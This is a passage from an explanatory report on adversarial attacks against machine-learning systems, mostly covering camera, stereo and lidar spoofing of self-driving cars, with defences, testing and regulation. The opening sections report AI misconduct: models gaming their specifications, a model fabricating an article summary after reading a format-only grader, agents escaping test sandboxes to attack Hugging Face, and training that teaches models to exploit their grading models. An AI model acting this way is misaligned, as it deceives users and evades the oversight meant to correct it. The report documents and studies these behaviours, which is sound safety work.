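Models can carry these habits into ordinary use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) sets up eight situations in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a customer service bot has to send every customer a rating link, and can cheat by not sending it to angry ones. In another, a sales assistant can only reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. A third asks the model to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of the missing article.

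Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the situations. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models are all from 2025, so the ranking may no longer hold.

The more lasting result comes from a comparison of four pairs of openly available models, in which the second model was made by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average rise was 301% in coding situations and 43% in the others. Much of this training uses code, so the difference fits the idea that models learn to game on the kinds of tasks they train on. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat.

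Telling a model not to use a particular trick reduced gaming in every model except one that had rarely gamed to begin with. It nearly eliminated gaming in the sales test but helped less with code. The researchers point out that a real developer couldn't write such a precise warning because they wouldn't know every trick in advance. Allowing models to skip an impossible task cut made-up summaries to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for the rest.

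In July 2026, AI agents escaped what were meant to be isolated environments, where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In an investigation published that August, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers.

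METR worded this finding cautiously, and a motive is harder to establish than a message count. If it is right, the agents broke into another company's computers to learn about their own scoring program. That goes well beyond the made-up summary, and beyond Claude Sonnet 3.7 reading a scoring program that was in its own working folder.

### FAR AI's argument and the sceptics' reply

FAR AI, a research organisation whose staff took part in the attack on KataGo, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that such problems threaten most plans for making advanced AI safe. These plans usually rely on a helper, a second AI system that trains or checks the main one, for example by grading its answers. According to the paper, all current machine learning systems doing difficult tasks, including helpers, have weaknesses that a moderately well-funded attacker can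 find. When a helper's score is the training signal, whatever fools the helper earns a reward, so training pushes the main system towards exploiting the helper's weaknesses. The main system may therefore learn to get high scores from the helper without becoming safe.

The risk depends on how the developer uses the helper. FAR AI rates it as high when the main system trains on a learned reward, and as low to medium when the system only imitates human examples, because it then gains little by fooling anyone. The risk is also lower when the helper only tests the finished system, since the system can't train against it. But some of the risk returns if the developer keeps changing the training until the test gives a good result.

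More than three years ago, FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It calls these estimates subjective.

Sceptics can reply that judges improve along with the systems they grade. FAR AI concedes that greater ability often brings some robustness, and that many of today's failures may come from incompetence. The tests of blank answers partly support this. On the general questions in the table above, o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1% on average, although on another set o1 accepted one of the ten responses 10.8% of the time. By the exposure formula, a phrase that makes up 1% of a model's answers and fools the judge 1% of the time would earn a reward only about once in 39 steps. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation in Lyu and colleagues'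 main experiments was 1.92 rewards per step, about 75 times as much. Developers can also stop training early, limit how far the model moves from its starting point, have people check samples, and retrain the judge when something goes wrong. The training runs with a hardened judge show that retraining can work.

This works well against crude loopholes but less well against subtle ones. Zhao and colleagues noticed their problem because the answers shrank to a few words. If a model instead learned what Yang's program learned about AI reviewers, its answers would become longer and more persuasive, and the judge's scores would rise as they do in a successful run. People checking samples would have to read closely enough to notice that the content had not improved, and developers use AI judges partly because people don't have time to do that.

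## Protecting systems whose inputs can be staged

Stickers can hide a stop sign from a car's camera, so many people suggest giving the car another sensor. This would defeat some tricks outright. In a 2025 video, the YouTuber Mark Rober put up a wall printed with a picture of an open road, and a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove into it. According to PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* (2025), Rober was using an older version of Autopilot. He compared the Tesla with a car that had *lidar*, a sensor that times laser pulses to measure the distance to a wall, no matter what is printed on it.

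But Rober's wall was made to fool a camera. An attacker who knows that a car has a second sensor can try to fool that sensor too.

### How two cameras measure distance

A cheaper way to measure distance is to use two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two pictures, while a distant one appears in almost the same place. Software looks for the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted. This shift is called the *disparity*, d, and the distance Z follows from similar triangles:

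Z = f·B/d

Here B is the baseline, the distance between the cameras, and f is their focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and the baseline is 0.3 metres, which *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes as common in self-driving systems. A point 10 metres away then has a disparity of 30 pixels, and a point 40 metres away has one of 7.5 pixels. A one-pixel error changes the first distance by about 30 centimetres and the second by about 5 metres. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a wider baseline makes distant objects easier to measure but leaves more places that only one camera can see.

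The whole method depends on finding the right match. For a pixel x in the left picture, the software tries different disparities and picks the one with the lowest cost C(x, d), which measures how different the two places look. This works well on a surface with unique details. On stripes that repeat every s pixels, *DepthVanish* (2025) describes the problem as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s)

for any whole number n. Each stripe looks like the next, so several distances fit the pictures equally well.

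The size of the resulting error is easy to work out for a flat surface facing the cameras. If its stripes repeat every w metres and the software matches a stripe to one that is n places along, it calculates a distance of

Z′ = Z·B/(B + n·w)

If the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and the stripes repeat every 10 centimetres, an error of one stripe makes the surface seem 0.75 or 1.5 times as far away as it is. A car 20 metres ahead would appear 15 or 30 metres away. The ratio doesn't depend on the true distance, so the error can persist as the cameras approach. The stop-sign stickers, by contrast, often stopped working at close range.

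### Stripes on a fence and squares on a car

In September 2026, a team led by Sara Rampazzi at the University of Florida, working with two Japanese universities, announced that it had found this weakness in several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and AI models. When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, a self-driving vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) gives no success rates or distances, and the team will not present the full study until November. The announcement is good evidence that the effect exists on real equipment, but not of how often it would work on a road.

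Rampazzi points out that the problem can arise without an attacker, because ordinary fences have stripes too. Her team changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. The team tested these defences in simulation and on a real vehicle. The announcement includes no mention of a test against an attacker who knew about the defences and tried to get around them.

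A repeating pattern doesn't always work. In the *DepthVanish* test, a small patch with a plain repeating pattern was 7 metres from the cameras, and the software estimated 7.1 metres. *DepthVanish* concludes that a small patch needs a more carefully designed structure. The Florida team says a small pattern can be enough if the attacker places it well. Placement may therefore explain part of the difference, but this will be hard to judge before the full study appears.

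*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a pattern for the surface of a car that makes the car blend into the background in a stereo vision system's distance estimates. In tests, the pattern caused a complete driving system to miss obstacles and plan bad routes. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack that uses light instead. Two projectors shone at a stereo camera from 9 metres away made the software mistake the glare from one for the glare from the other and report a nearby object.

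A stereo camera makes one measurement from two pictures, so spoiling either picture can spoil the result. The two lenses do not work as separate sensors that check each other. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a commercial stereo camera with a scratched glass cover over one lens and the other lens clean. Part of the scene appeared as a solid false surface much closer to the camera.

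### Lasers that erase a pedestrian

Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse, so it doesn't have to match pictures. The distance is c·t/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the pulse's round-trip time. An echo from a pedestrian 40 metres away returns after about 267 nanoseconds. But the receiver also picks up light from other sources, so an attacker with a laser of the right wavelength can flood it with pulses. This can hide the true echo among false ones and make the pedestrian disappear from the *point cloud*, the lidar's three-dimensional map of its surroundings.

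Some newer lidars have a defence called *pulse fingerprinting*, which manufacturers added to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another. The lidar apparently sends pulses in pairs, varies the interval between them, and accepts only echoes with the same interval. An attacker who fires pulses fast enough will match some intervals by chance, but firing that fast overheats the attacker's laser.

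In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) worked out when the lidar would be pointing toward them and rested their laser for the remainder of each scan, which let them fire it more than 25 times as fast. On three commercial lidars, the attack removed over 96% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

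They also built a device that could track a car from the roadside and aim at its lidar from 110 metres away. Against a car at 60 km/h, the older flooding attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance. The new attack, designed for lidars with fingerprinting, succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. If the lidar recovered at that point and the obstacle stood beside the attacker, the car would have 1.2 seconds to notice the obstacle before it had to brake.

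A lidar can make its pulses harder to imitate. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, built a lidar chip that randomly varies both the interval between two pulses and their relative strength. An attacker who knows exactly how the defence works still can't predict the next pair. Under the flooding attack, with a pedestrian at 40 metres, 73% of measurements survived with the defence and none survived without it. Several of the researchers had also worked on the roadside attack.

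The researchers acknowledge the defence's limits. They tested it indoors against only the older attack, and applied the strength check afterwards to two recorded scans instead of running it on the chip. An attacker who caught the lidar's own pulses and sent them back would get around the defence. More elaborate fingerprints need extra pulses, which mean either a shorter range or more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

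### When one object fools both sensors

The case for a second sensor usually rests on multiplication. If an attack fools each of two sensors 10% of the time, and the two fail independently, it fools both only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the same object fools both whenever it fools either, the figure is still 10%, and the second sensor has added nothing. For cases in between,

P(both fail) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

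where p is each sensor's failure rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the result from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

Engineers can estimate ρ from ordinary driving, but an attacker will look for the objects that make it as high as possible. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Chen, Liu, Li and co-authors, 2021) did this by changing an object's shape. Unlike colour, shape affects both the camera picture and the lidar's point cloud, so a single computer search could look for a shape that hid the object from both. The paper reports success rates above 90% across several kinds of object and several methods of combining the sensors, which leaves little room for the two sensors' failures to be independent. Tests with 3D-printed versions confirmed that real cameras and lidars could capture the effect.

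Attackers can also exploit what one of the sensors cannot measure. A single camera shows a car's direction but not its exact distance, so false lidar points at the wrong distance may still agree with the image. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an attack that kept the two sensors consistent this way and worked against systems that combined them. It also describes reflective objects that, in the right positions, hid a vehicle from camera, lidar and radar together. Duke University's *WARNING* (2022), which announced an attack on camera and lidar combined, suggested adding stereo cameras or sharing data with nearby cars. The Florida result shows that stereo cameras have their own weakness, but an attacker would have to exploit it at the same place and time as the other sensors' weaknesses.

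Outside cars, some systems use an infrared depth sensor to check that a photograph shows a real scene and not a picture of a screen. Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) used an inexpensive optical filter to make the colour camera record a portrait while the infrared sensor detected a physical object with a suitable shape. This got past leading detection methods. Thermal cameras, another common suggestion, can report nonexistent obstacles because of other heat sources, according to heise online's *Study*.

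Even when two sensors fail independently, someone has to decide what the system should do when they disagree. A car can brake if either sensor reports an obstacle, or only if both do. With a third sensor, it can follow the majority. If an attack fools each sensor 10% of the time, independently of the others, the results are:

| The car brakes if an obstacle appears to | Attack hides a real obstacle | Attack creates a false one |
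|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two sensors | 1% | 19% |
| Both of two sensors | 19% | 1% |
| At least two of three sensors | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A designer with two sensors therefore can't get the full benefit against both kinds of attack. Most would make the car brake if either sensor reports an obstacle, because hitting a person is much worse than stopping for nothing. This choice nearly doubles an attacker's chance of making the car stop.

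### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise. The group opposed the cars' use on public streets, and California was about to decide whether to let the two companies expand their paid services in the city. A car with a cone on its bonnet switched on its hazard lights and stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone.

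The car's response was reasonable. An object on the bonnet may block a sensor or be the result of a collision, and the usual safety rule is to stop when in doubt. The protesters wanted the car to stop, and they could trigger that rule without making the car misread anything, because there really was a cone on the bonnet.

This is hard to fix by making the car less cautious. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for no reason, the car should stop whenever the chance that a person is in the way exceeds 1 in 1,000. An attacker therefore only has to raise the car's estimate of that chance slightly above 1 in 1,000. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes earlier work that placed false lidar points very close to a vehicle, and points like these might be enough to keep a waiting car from moving off. Rampazzi also warns that unexpected hard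 braking is a hazard for the vehicles behind.

Refusing to answer also makes a system less useful if doubtful cases are common. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) tested twelve versions of networks that estimate distance from a picture, using 404 stereo photographs of misleading scenes, such as a screen showing a video. The networks were fooled on 33.4% of the images. The paper's own system used the second viewpoint, 63 millimetres to the side, to choose between two explanations of each scene, and gave no answer when it couldn't tell. It answered for only a minority of the images. Raising the threshold on an age check has a similar drawback, since it turns away many adults.

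The rule also gives no protection when the system is confident but wrong. A false match between two stripes can look as good as the true one, and KataGo estimated that it was almost certain to win until one move before it lost its stones.

A better fallback would depend on what has happened. A car could slow down first, pull over if the problem continues, and send pictures to a remote operator, who would see at once that the object was a traffic cone. But the company would still have to send somebody to remove it, which costs far more than placing a cone, so protesters could cheaply keep many cars off the road. The remedy is then probably legal or political, because the dispute is over whether people want the cars there, and better sensors can't resolve that.

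### Four ways to limit the damage

If an attacker can sometimes make a system misread its input, the operator can try to make each misreading less useful. *Human review* works best when the reviewer can see something the system can't, as when a bank teller looks at the customer as well as the cheque. A reviewer who sees only the staged evidence may make the same mistake as the system, as people did when they watched the robot hand hover in front of a ball. People also misjudge evidence in their own ways. Sören Auer, for example, rejected a paper because of a hidden instruction that the conference had put in it.

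The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. If a service receives a million pictures a day and sends the most doubtful 1% to people who spend 30 seconds on each, the reviews take about 83 hours of work a day. An attacker can add to this by uploading thousands of doubtful pictures. A system driving a car in traffic has no time to wait for human review.

An operator can also *limit what the system may do based on a single reading*. For example, a confirmation step would have given the user a chance to stop the attack that used hidden text to steal calendar data from Google's assistant. Each request briefly interrupts the user, though, and users who see too many may start approving them without reading.

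If a car travelling at 60 km/h waits half a second for another sensor to confirm an obstacle, it travels 8 metres before it starts its 20-metre braking distance. If it brakes gently while it waits, at 2 metres per second squared, the delay adds only about 6 metres to the total, and a false alarm slows the car by less than 4 km/h. That is a reasonable compromise for an obstacle 60 metres ahead, but at 20 metres the car has no room to wait.

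*Rate limits* slow the search for a working attack by trial and error. Each of the roadside advertisements that misled driving models took about 6,000 queries to develop. A limit of 20 queries a day would stretch this to 300 days, but someone with 100 accounts would still finish in three. The limit therefore has to apply to something harder to get than an account, such as a payment card or a verified phone number. Even that may not be enough, since Weckert collected 99 SIM cards.

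Rate limits also don't stop attackers from practicing elsewhere. An attacker can rent the same model of car, download the same Go program, or develop the attack on a similar model and hope it works on the target. Limits also inconvenience honest users, because an adult who looks young may need several attempts at an age check. They are still worth having where the attacker can't get a copy of the system, and they are easy to introduce.

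The strongest of the four is *confirmation through a channel that the attacker does not control*. Attacks on a car's estimate of its own position are a good example. Many self-driving systems find their position by comparing lidar readings with a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used lasers to create position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three popular methods it tested. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made the attack work in cities and indoors, where the amount of detail had often made it fail.

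Nagata and colleagues then found a defence in equipment that such vehicles commonly have. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation inside the vehicle, so a laser aimed at the lidar doesn't affect them. If the lidar indicates the car has moved sideways by a lane but the inertial sensors have recorded no such movement, something is wrong. They report that this check accurately detected the attacks and greatly reduced position errors.

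Inertial sensors can't replace lidar, because their errors build up. If the measured acceleration is off by a constant 0.02 metres per second squared, the calculated position is wrong by 1 metre after 10 seconds and by 36 metres after a minute. The check is therefore best at catching sudden jumps, and an attacker who moves the apparent position very slowly might stay within the normal error.

Other independent channels have other weaknesses. A stored map can show a car a stop sign that stickers have hidden, but it won't include temporary signs that workers put up that morning. Data from nearby cars could show that an obstacle is fake, but an attacker could fake the nearby cars too, as researchers did on Waze. For each new channel, the operator has to ask how an attacker would get control of it, and whether the same object, account or laser could compromise both the new channel and the original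 one.

### Testing what the system finally does

As with the stop-sign stickers, a misread input leads to an accident only if later steps go wrong too. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving vehicles, traces these steps for many kinds of attack. For example, removing an object from the lidar data leads to a collision only if the system relies mainly on lidar when it combines data from its sensors and the attack continues with little interruption until the car is close to the object.

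Suppose an attack removes an obstacle from the lidar data 96% of the time, the combined system then misses the obstacle in 30% of those cases, and the car fails to brake in time after half of those misses. The chance of a collision is 0.96 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 14%. Only the first figure resembles anything researchers have measured on a fast-moving car. The other two are invented, and a manufacturer would need to replace them with results from its own vehicles.

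A useful test starts with a written threat model. For a delivery robot, the model might include an attacker who can print patterns, buy a laser, rent the same robot for a week, and try as often as they like. It should list unwanted stops as failures, along with collisions, because otherwise the testers will count a robot that freezes on the pavement as a success.

The testers should then receive a full description of the defences and enough time to design attacks against them. Nonaka and colleagues stated that their attacker might know how the lidar chip's defence worked, but they tested only an attack designed before the defence existed. The 73% is therefore an estimate of how well the defence works against an attacker who hasn't adapted to it. The difference can be large. In tests of KataGo's defences, an adversary that had stopped winning altogether went back to winning most of its games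 after further training.

Trials with real equipment catch problems that simulations miss, but they also involve compromises. When Sato and colleagues let driving software control a vehicle during their attack, the vehicle failed to detect a mock car and drove into it. For safety, they ran this test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. Their tests at 60 km/h measured what the lidar detected, not whether a self-driving car would brake. No test combined high speed with automatic control, so the evidence for a high-speed crash comes from combining the results of the two kinds of test.

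Testers also need an independent measurement of the truth. In the physical trials for *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, a ground vehicle approached two patches from 10 metres away to 2 metres and took about 144 pairs of pictures per test. The vehicle had no lidar, so the researchers also used stereo pictures to estimate the true distances. They took steps to make these estimates reliable, but a laser rangefinder or a tape measure would have been more convincing.

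Even if an attack fails in all of 30 independent drives, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 drives with no successes, and even then the result applies only to that attack. The manufacturer must also run the same car without an attacker and count how often it stops unnecessarily, since a car that brakes at every fence would pass all the other tests.

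### What standards and laws require

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST AI 100-2 (2025), is voluntary guidance, though a customer could make parts of it binding by writing them into a contract. It gives developers common terms for attacks and describes defences and their weaknesses, including the loss of accuracy that adversarial training can cause. A company can follow it closely and still sell a vulnerable product.

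UN Regulation 155 binds carmakers in the places that apply it, including the European Union, Britain and Japan. In the EU, it has covered new types of vehicle since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must run a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, test its protections before approval, and monitor for attacks afterwards. The United States does not belong to the underlying agreement, so the regulation doesn't cover a robotaxi built for San Francisco.

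An annex to the regulation lists threats manufacturers must consider. Most concern software, messages and access to the vehicle's systems, but the list also includes false satellite-positioning signals and Sybil attacks, which simulate many vehicles on the road. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, which could cover stickers and lasers. The regulation sets no minimum success rate for a car facing a printed pattern, which leaves much to what the manufacturer and the approval authority consider relevant.

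Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. "Where appropriate", the protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, poisoned training data and several other attacks. The phrase "where appropriate" gives the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, considerable room to argue about what its product needs, and the article sets no numerical standard.

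The duty covers only the uses that the Act classes as high-risk. A program that marks students' exams counts as high-risk, for example, while one that grades another model's answers during training generally doesn't. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as a missile's target recognition. Article 15(5) doesn't apply directly to cars, but under the Act the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it makes new rules under vehicle law.

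The EU has also postponed these duties for providers of high-risk systems, the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, such as marking exams, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts.
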